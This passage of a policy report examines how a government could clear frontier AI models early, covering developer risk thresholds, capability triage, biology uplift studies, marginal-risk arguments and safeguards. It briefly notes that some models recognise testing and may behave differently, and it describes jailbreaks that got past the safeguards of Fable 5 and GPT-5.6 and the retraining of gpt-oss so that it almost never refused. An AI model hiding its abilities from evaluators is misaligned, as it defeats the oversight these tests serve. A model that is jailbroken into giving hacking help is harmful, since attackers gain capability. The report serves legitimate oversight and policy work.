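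| Google | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | No generative AI |
| Microsoft | Helps someone with a science education make a known weapon, or an expert a novel one | Helps people with low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks | Current tools, including open-weight models |

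The choice of baseline can decide whether a model passes. A model may help novices much more than a 2021 search engine would, but only a little more than the chatbots they already have. The same test results could therefore put it above OpenAI's threshold and below Microsoft's. A reviewer told that a model is "below the threshold" needs to know which baseline the company used.

The missing entry for Anthropic matters in the United States because the executive order's classified benchmark covers only hacking. Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no hacking threshold for a reviewer to compare the results with. The policy also says that the company cannot yet give much detail in advance about which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic can therefore use better tests as they appear, but an outsider can't check the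 result against a pass mark set beforehand.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, but OpenAI (2026) still calls the older *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach. The older document defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new one sorts most risks into three tiers and includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. However, its second and third tiers for biology and hacking largely repeat the older "High" and "Critical" thresholds. A model just below the second tier may therefore be safe by the older definition of severe harm but not by the newer one.

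Google's framework comes closest to defining the margin in terms of time. It sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to give warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google can test more often or adjust the alert thresholds. It can also adjust a threshold that a model has already reached, if its staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level. That is reasonable when the threshold was set too low, but a government reviewer should ask whether the developer moved any threshold after seeing the results.

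### Microsoft's quick check as triage

Microsoft's framework is the clearest example of a quick first sorting followed by a longer test. Its staff run the company's most advanced models through what it calls a leading-indicator assessment, a set of benchmarks for six general abilities:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long texts
- spatial understanding
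- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

If a model shows frontier-level ability, it gets a deeper assessment with stronger elicitation and, in some cases, outside experts. That assessment rates the model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in each dangerous field. Models rated low or medium can go ahead with ordinary safeguards, while those rated high or critical need further review and protection. Microsoft runs the quick check during and after pre-training, after post-training and before deployment, then at least every six months.

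The quick check takes little work because the benchmarks already exist and computers can do most of the scoring. It can save a lot of effort at a company like Microsoft, which develops many models designed for speed and low cost. A benchmark qualifies only if the best models typically score below 70 percent, so that a strong new model can still score clearly higher. It must also contain enough questions to average out random variation in the model's answers.

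The main weakness for a government is that none of the six abilities is itself dangerous. Microsoft chose them as precursors, on the theory that a model needs strong general skills before it can plan a serious attack. The theory fits general-purpose chatbots fairly well, but a model trained on genetic sequences might do badly at software engineering and still be useful to someone designing a pathogen. Microsoft plans to replace the general benchmarks with direct tests of dangerous abilities as those tests mature. A government using this method now should add at least one hacking test and one biology test to the quick check.

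The published framework also omits the score that counts as frontier-level. An official who adopted the method would have to choose a score, and could start with one well below that of the weakest model that has ever needed a high rating.

OpenAI and Google sort models in a similar way. OpenAI runs automated tests with preset warning levels. If a model stays below them, OpenAI's internal safety group may conclude that no further work is needed, and otherwise it can order a "deep dive" with human experts or laboratory studies. Google uses lightweight versions of its tests to check whether an updated model is still below the thresholds. A developer that has done this sorting can hand over the results on the first day of a hold, which would shorten the government's screen.

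### What biology tests show about real danger

Automated tests are least convincing in biology, because making a weapon involves manual work that no benchmark reproduces. Leading models beat experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices do the physical work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, on tasks that together represented building a virus from genetic material. They registered their analysis plan before they knew which group had done better, and independent judges decided who had succeeded.

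AI help made no significant difference. Four of the 77 people who had it completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 who did not (6.6 percent). A reviewer who had looked only at the written tests would have expected a much larger effect. The trial therefore suggests that passing a written test is weak evidence of danger, at least for models from mid-2025.

The trial is less useful as proof of safety, because so few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a real benefit. It would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6 percent. The group with AI help did better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI help made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (a small disadvantage)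 to 2.6 (a large advantage).

The models in the trial were also well over a year old by the end of 2026. Such a study takes months to organize and run, so nobody could repeat it for each new model within a 30-day hold. A reviewer can use the trial's results to judge how much to rely on written tests, but not to clear a newer model.

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one is in the table, and the higher one concerns novel weapons that could cause a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches the higher threshold if a well-funded team can use it instead of recruiting one of the world's few specialists, who number perhaps in the hundreds. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold. The decision also covers Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

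Testing for the higher threshold is difficult because nobody can ethically have a team develop a new weapon to see whether it works. Testers have to combine results from harmless parts of the process with the opinions of experts who have worked with the model. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the same judgment for the previous version, pointed out that Anthropic relies on labor-intensive tests. The most recent automated test for the higher threshold that the reviewers knew of was an RNA sequence design task, which Anthropic had introduced in May. A government checking the judgment would need biologists, who are scarce, and couldn't do it in a two-week screen.

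In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Such a jump could occur, for example, on a project with ten steps that must all succeed. A model that gets each step right 70 percent of the time completes the project in 2.8 percent of attempts (0.7^10) and has about a 24 percent chance of failing all 50 attempts in a test. If the next version gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it completes the project in 35 percent of attempts. Testers who looked only at finished projects would have seen almost no successes before a serious danger appeared one release later.

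*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding warning levels between the two thresholds, based on how far a model reduces the individual obstacles to making a weapon. In the example, testers would have noticed the high success rate on single steps well before the model could finish the project. Anthropic already takes some precautions before a model reaches the higher threshold. When it judged that Mythos 5 had reached only the lower one, it introduced protective measures for both. If early clearance used warning levels, a model that reached one would stay in review, even if it were still below the higher threshold.

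### When the model passes

An inability argument relies on the model failing proxy tasks. When the model passes one, the reviewer loses that piece of evidence, but the pass doesn't show that the model is dangerous. OpenAI makes the same distinction in its governance framework, where failing some tests can help rule out a new level of danger but passing them can't establish it. As models improve, they pass more of the cheap tests, so the reviewer has to find harder ones or turn to slow and expensive studies with people.

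This happened with hacking in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of internal testing, the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do this, but its tests were no longer hard enough to rule it out. The company tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new rules.

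OpenAI generally treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold when the company can't rule this out, and a government should follow the same rule for early clearance. The reviewer should end a hold only after showing that the danger is out of the model's reach, because finding no proof of danger doesn't rule it out. A reviewer who can't say which task the model failed should keep the model in review.

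Some models can recognize when someone is testing them and may act differently, so failing a dangerous-capability test does not always mean a model lacks the capability.

Inability arguments are therefore of little use for clearing the strongest models. OpenAI had already placed GPT-5.6 Sol at the High threshold for hacking before Astra, and Mythos 5 had reached Anthropic's lower threshold for biology. The developer of such a model can still argue that it falls short of the next threshold, but must then rely on safeguards to address the dangers below that threshold. Inability arguments are much stronger for small models and for flagships from developers well behind the leaders, which are also the models that a triage process most needs to remove from the queue.

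### Developers' own results and government tests

Much of the evidence available at the start of a hold will come from the developer. Its staff have worked with the model for months, know which prompts and tools suit it, and can produce a version that doesn't refuse requests. Government testers may have only days, so they can miss abilities the developer has already found.

The developer also benefits from a low score. Even without deliberate under-testing, staff hoping for a launch may stop looking for dangerous capabilities once the model has failed a fair number of times. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's latest rules, criticizes the company for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Anthropic concedes in its policy that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties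 decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether each argument is adequate.

When a developer reports that its model can do something dangerous, as OpenAI did with Astra, the reviewer can usually accept the finding without repeating the test, because the admission is against the developer's own interest. The reviewer still needs to check a report that the model could not do something dangerous.

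Checking a sample of test results takes far less time than repeating every test. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed all 200 tasks in a hacking test, and government testers rerun 20 of them, chosen at random, with their own tools. If the model could solve 10 percent of the tasks with those tools, the testers would have an 88 percent chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.9^20). With 30 tasks, the chance would be 96 percent. The testers should use their own set-up rather than only copy the developer's, which would repeat any mistakes in its elicitation. They should also add some tasks the developer has never seen, in case the model or its supporting software was tuned to the known ones.

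Government testers can also use classified information, and they can give every company's models the same tasks, tools and budgets, which makes the scores comparable. OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so its own results in that field are incomplete. The same may be true of some attacks on military or industrial systems. For those dangers, a model's failure to complete the developer's test tasks can't support early clearance unless government testers get the same result.

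If outsiders succeed on just one of the 20 sampled tasks, the model should get the full review, even if its corrected score is still below the threshold. A success would mean that the developer's elicitation was too weak to find an ability that outsiders found in a few days, which makes the other 180 failures doubtful too.

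## Arguments that a release adds little risk

When testing shows that a model has dangerous capabilities, its developer can no longer claim that it is too weak to do harm. The developer can still argue that clearing the model early would change little, because criminals can already download one that is just as capable. This argument concerns marginal risk, which is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it.

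Suppose criminals have a 1 percent chance each year of using AI to carry out a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage, and releasing a new model would raise the chance to 1.2 percent. The marginal risk of the release is 0.2 percentage points a year, or $20 million in expected damage. If anyone could already download an equally capable model, the release might raise the chance only to 1.01 percent, adding $1 million in expected damage a year, even though the new model would be just as dangerous in itself.

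Comparing a model with a reference model doesn't measure how much risk its release would add. A model can match its reference and still add a lot of risk if only a restricted group could use the reference, as with Mythos Preview. Conversely, a model far ahead of its developer's previous one may add almost no risk if people can already download equally capable rival models.

A low marginal risk makes a mistaken clearance less harmful, but it doesn't make the model more likely to pass the full review, so the reviewer still has to estimate the chance that it would fail. If freely available equivalents reduce the harm from a mistaken clearance from 99 times that of a needless hold to 9 times, the reviewer can accept a 10 percent chance of failure instead of 1 percent.

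### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure. They designed it for open-weight models and deliberate misuse, but a reviewer can apply the same six steps to a closed model:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model. "Hacking" is too broad, because finding software flaws and writing malware need separate analyses.
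2. Estimate the risk that already exists without the release.
3. Describe the existing defenses, such as spam filters, software updates and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that the release would let attackers do more than they can now.
5. Work out how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using the new model themselves.
6. Write down the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also applied the steps to two threats. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had already caused harm and good defenses were lacking. They found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had other tools for this and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models.

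The finding about software flaws is now out of date. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Researchers ran the experiment, but criminals can download the same model. Kapoor and colleagues had said that their finding assumed no dramatic change in the balance between attackers and defenders. A developer asking for early clearance should also list such assumptions, so that later reviewers can tell when the argument no longer holds.

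Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the procedure. It doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. It also covers only intentional misuse, so an AI agent that breaks into a company's network without being asked to needs a separate analysis.

The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has since added evidence on two of the steps. Its second update, from November 2025, reported that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so an estimate of existing risk can go out of date within months. According to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), the full 2026 edition found that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace, and called for stronger critical infrastructure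 and a greater capacity to respond to new threats. Once anyone can download a model, defenders have to rely mainly on protecting the likely targets of misuse.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI considered marginal risk when deciding whether to release its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025. Attackers can retrain an open-weight model, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as a skilled attacker could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch.

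The researchers first trained the model until it almost never refused. They then trained one version to do well at biology, using a web browser, and another to do well at hacking, using 264 security puzzles. For comparison, they tested three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both fields.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others, but it was generally the strongest open-weight model. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Without the extra training or a browser, at least one other open-weight model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological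 capability but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier. Their comparison may have overstated the added capability, because they gave the extra training only to gpt-oss.

In hacking, the retrained model scored below o3 on every test, and no model completed any task in the simulated networks without hints. The researchers used only o3 as a baseline for hacking, so their case for release there was an inability argument. They showed that gpt-oss lacked important hacking skills, but not how much it added to what other open-weight models could do.

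According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company used the results to assess whether attackers could bring the model up to the High threshold and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model stayed below High in both fields even after the retraining, and the tests contributed to the decision to release it. Because gpt-oss stayed below the threshold and also didn't significantly advance those abilities, the case doesn't show whether OpenAI would have released a model above the threshold on the ground that it added little.

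### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Open-weight models are the natural baseline for marginal risk because nobody can take them back. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured their overall lag behind closed models with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

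The lag for open-weight models is about twice as long in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, bases its estimate on Epoch AI's hacking index. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British AI Security Institute found that the lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and has since become somewhat shorter than Epoch AI's estimate.

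| Source | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Raschka | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

The two hacking estimates may differ partly because they use different dates. The British institute counted from the release of the closed models to the release of the open ones. Epoch AI counted up to October, some weeks after GLM-5.3 came out. A lag grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on November 4. A reviewer should calculate the lag as of the day of the decision.

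A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. The average four-month gap between open and closed models on Epoch AI's general index is about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Closed models may be even further ahead than this, since companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Private models hardly affect marginal risk, though, unless someone steals them.

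The scores are more useful than the lag for deciding a particular case. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on the hacking index, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171. A developer could reasonably argue that attackers already had something better if its new model scored 150, but not if it scored 170. Some scores rest on only a few tests, so a score of 158 would be too close to GLM-5.3's to decide the case.

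### Releasing a model before its open equivalent arrives

A developer may also argue that there is little point in holding a closed model now if an open-weight equivalent will arrive in six months. In June, Uren (2026) made a related argument about the restrictions on Mythos in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. By Epoch AI's later scores, this was premature, since even GLM-5.3, which came out after Uren's article, scored 160 on the hacking index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview.

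If an equivalent model is expected, releasing a model early adds risk only until the equivalent comes out, but it still adds some. Suppose free access to a certain level of hacking ability adds 0.6 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster. Releasing a model six months before its equivalent would then add about 0.3 points. The real figure could be higher because the first months, when defenders have had the least time to fix their software, are the most dangerous.

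In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits an argument from earlier in October that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of much change. Lambert thought a leak would have sped up existing trends without causing a sudden jump in risk. After a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, which people called "Black October", Lambert still largely stood by the argument but doubted that "fine" was the right word.

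The calm after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence that a leak of Mythos Preview in April would have done little harm, because defenders used the time in between to find vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that organizations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 in critical software. If the model had leaked in April, attackers would have been looking for the same flaws at the same time. A reviewer who accepts that an equivalent model is coming should therefore ask what defenders could do before it arrives.

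### Why a guarded model is a poor baseline for an open one

The models available to attackers may refuse malicious requests at different rates. Suppose a closed model and an open-weight one would each succeed at half of the attacks they attempted. The closed model's safeguards block 98 percent of malicious requests, while criminals have trained the open one to accept them all. Out of 100 requests, criminals would get one successful attack from the closed model and 50 from the open one. Yet both models would get the same score on a capability test run with the safeguards switched off.

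If the open-weight model's developer cited the closed model to show that attackers already had this ability, the reviewer would miss nearly all of the added risk. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as having High capability in biology. A few weeks later, it compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that rarely refused, rather than with ChatGPT Agent. It used this version of o3 as an upper limit on what attackers could get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. This is a reasonable estimate of the most an attacker could achieve, but it overstates what most criminals already have.

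Criminals can still get some help from a guarded model. The *International AI Safety Report* update found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe. The reviewer needs to estimate how much of the existing model's ability criminals actually obtain, which is somewhere between none and all of it.

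The argument is much stronger when the new model is closed and guarded and the baseline is open and unguarded. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, and the same attacks failed against guarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. However, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar finding by the nonprofit SaferAI, in whose tests the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks. A new closed model that was clearly worse at hacking than GLM-5.3 would give attackers little they didn't already have, even if its own safeguards failed completely.

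### Rules that already use the argument

The European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* relies on this reasoning to exempt some models from its rules against model theft. Commitment 6 exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. An unofficial online copy of the code still had this wording in August 2026.

The exemption uses a suitable baseline, because a thief who copies a model's weights escapes the developer's filters, just as someone who downloads an open-weight model does. The new model must also be weaker than the existing one, so even a slightly more capable model does not qualify. The exemption removes only the security duties, so the developer must still assess the model's risks and apply suitable safeguards.

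The wording doesn't make clear whether a model must be inferior overall or at each dangerous skill. A developer might therefore claim the exemption for a model that is worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro at most tasks but better than any open-weight model at hacking. A government that adopts this rule for early clearance should compare the new model with the best open-weight model at each dangerous skill.

Some companies have also allowed themselves to relax their requirements when a rival is less careful. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower its safeguards for a field if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that field without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly,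 and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, included a looser version of this argument. It allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its required safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. The company reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation.

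A government reviewer should not clear a model because a rival is expected to release a similar one, since the rival may delay its release or add safeguards. OpenAI's policy is a better rule, because it requires the company to confirm that a rival's release has changed the risks before lowering its own safeguards in response. If a company lowers its safeguards under such a policy, the reviewer should check whether any earlier clearance relied on them.

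### Each release raises the baseline for the next

Small increases in risk can add up even when every estimate is correct. Suppose the yearly risk of a disaster is 1 percent, and a reviewer clears any model that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points. After five releases that each add the full 0.2 points, the risk has doubled to 2 percent. In the earlier example of a $10 billion attack, expected damage would rise from $100 million a year to $200 million, although no single release added more than $20 million.

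A relative limit would be worse. If each release could increase the existing risk by a fifth, five releases would raise a 1 percent risk to about 2.5 percent (1.2^5 ≈ 2.49). In their study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues advised developers of open-weight models to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without a clear jump in risk from any one of them.

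Comparing each new model with the last fully reviewed one keeps small increases in capability from building up. But the baseline for marginal risk can still rise, because it also includes every rival's releases, some of which are never reviewed. The American framework reportedly leaves out open models, so a model like GLM-5.3 can raise the baseline even if no official has assessed it.

Added risk is the right measure for a single decision, since refusing the fifth release would not undo the first four. But a reviewer who sets a clearance rule is in effect deciding about all five releases, and should compare a world with all of them to a world with none. The baseline can also fall, because companies fix flaws and improve their defenses between releases. A reviewer can allow for that when there is evidence, such as a measured drop in successful attacks.

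One way to limit the risk that builds up over many releases is to measure it from a fixed date and cap the total. Suppose officials allow early clearances to add up to 0.5 points of risk in a year. Two models that each add 0.2 points can leave review early, but a third would bring the total to 0.6, so it stays for the full review. This treats the third developer less generously than the others for an identical model, but a few weeks' wait is easier to justify than a ban. The estimates will be rough, so the cap is mainly useful for making officials notice when many small additions have become a large one.

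### Two developers can cite each other

Marginal-risk arguments can also be circular. Suppose two companies submit equally capable models in the same week. The yearly risk is 1 percent with neither model on the market, 1.5 percent with either one, and 1.6 percent with both. Each company argues that its own model would add only 0.1 percentage points because the other's is about to come out. If the reviewer accepts both arguments, the risk rises by 0.6 points, but the companies have accounted for only 0.2 points between them.

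The reviewer can avoid this by counting only models that are already available, or by assessing the two models together. Among available models, one that people have downloaded is a more reliable baseline than one that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw a hosted model or strengthen its safeguards.

OpenAI's condition that its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's also limits the circularity. If two companies have this rule and one lowers its safeguards because the other's are weak, its safeguards must still be the stronger of the two, so the other company can't cite them as a reason to lower its own further. But if a third developer releases a model without safeguards, both companies could lower theirs almost to nothing, as long as they judged that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

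### The same ability for less money

A release can add harm without any new capability if it makes an existing one cheaper or easier to use. Fake sexual images are a clear example. People could make them with Photoshop long before AI image generators, but it took skill. Kapoor and colleagues explain that once someone has adapted an open image model to depict a particular person, others can use it with little expertise. Many such models run on an ordinary laptop or phone. A reviewer who asked only whether people could already make these images would have found no marginal risk.

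A lower price per attempt makes hacking more likely to succeed because attackers can try more times on the same budget. Suppose each attempt with a model costs $1,000 and has a 0.1 percent chance of breaking into a system. An attacker with $100,000 can make 100 attempts and has about a 10 percent chance of at least one success. If an equally capable model costs $100 an attempt, the same budget pays for 1,000 attempts, and the chance rises to about 63 percent. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of their professional-level hacking puzzles.

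Open-weight models often cost less to run. The Decoder, reporting on the British institute's comparison, notes that they are much cheaper than the older closed systems whose hacking results they match. Cheap models also help defenders, since a small company can use one to check its own software. How much they help depends on whether defenders can install a fix as quickly as attackers can exploit the flaw. In the Firefox experiment, the attacks were ready before users had the fix.

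A developer who argues that a release adds little risk should report the cost of a successful attack, including failed attempts, with both the new model and the best existing one. The developer should also estimate how many more people could use the new model and how much skill they would need. If a model matches GLM-5.3's hacking score at a tenth of the price, the reviewer should treat its release as an increase in risk.

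## Whether safeguards can count towards clearance

A developer whose model can do serious harm, and is better than anything attackers already have, can still argue that attackers won't be able to use it. Safeguards against misuse include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters that block them, monitoring that leads to account bans, and limits on who gets access. The argument works only for models that run on the developer's own servers, since users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

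Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 show why a reviewer can't ignore safeguards. They share one underlying model, so a reviewer who considered only ability would judge them equally dangerous. But Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards that block much of its help with hacking. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted organizations that defend important software.

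### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company, the US government, the British AI Security Institute and several private firms had already spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help. Freifeld and Shepardson reported for Reuters, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, that a person close to Anthropic said the government had approved the release.

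Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for the researchers and written code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would get hold of them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

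On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

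This was a recall and reinstatement after launch, and the government used export law instead of the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to. The episode is still useful to a reviewer because officials had to decide whether a model with dangerous abilities was guarded well enough for general use. It also shows the limits of testing safeguards before release, since weeks of work by several teams did not prevent a dispute three days after launch.

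### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the main technical change, a new classifier. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic worked with the government to train this one, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. When it blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

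CAISI examined the safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both versions were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could no longer publish its own assessments, so the public learned of this verdict from Anthropic, without test results. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier is probably not the only reason the government lifted the controls.

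Anthropic's promises probably mattered too. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick cited Anthropic's promises to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The company separately offered the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with staff to help the testers. It also promised to share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, supply computing power for joint research, and help write a common industry standard.

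These promises should make future reviews easier, but they don't set a minimum level of protection, so another developer couldn't tell from them how good its own safeguards would have to be.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6 Sol

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, the government asked it to limit the release because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. OpenAI began a preview on June 26. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reports that the preview covered about 20 partners, whom the government had approved individually.

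General release followed on July 9, after 13 days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) attributed it to further testing by CAISI and meetings with officials, during which OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. A White House official denied that the government had cleared anything, because no such permission was "required or granted". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*

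The best clue to those changes is in the two safety reports that OpenAI published with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July 9, states in its opening summary that OpenAI was taking a more conservative approach and that Sol's hacking safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. The summary in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) doesn't include this. The figure doesn't show how much the safeguards improved during the preview or how much potentially harmful activity still gets through, since a tenfold rise could take the blocked share from 1 percent to 10 percent or from 9 percent to 90 percent.

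According to the July report, however, the British institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in each of several rounds of safeguard testing, often within hours, even though OpenAI fixed what it found each time. These jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI had worked to fix the specific jailbreaks by launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

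The two decisions are hard to reconcile on the public evidence. The government forced Fable 5 off the market over what Anthropic describes as a narrow bypass, when nobody had found a universal one. Weeks later, it raised no public objection to the general release of GPT-5.6, whose safeguards had failed more broadly in tests. Officials may have had classified reasons. The British testers had unusual help with GPT-5.6, including the exact wording of the safety policy and the monitoring system's written reasoning, so real attackers would probably need longer. But without a shared way to judge how bad a jailbreak is, developers can't predict which failures will stop a release.

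### A scale for the severity of safeguard failures

Anthropic has proposed such a measure, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Other tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
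| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it works for | It works on a single software flaw | It works for many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works in one or two tries |
| Discoverability | How easily attackers can learn the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

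The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. The total sets the minimum level, so assessors can raise it if the formula understates the danger but can't lower it.

Capability gain depends on when someone measures it. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been a serious failure in December 2021 if we assume, as Anthropic does, that no other tool could find the flaw then. Every security scanner detects it today, so the same answer would now rate CJS-0.

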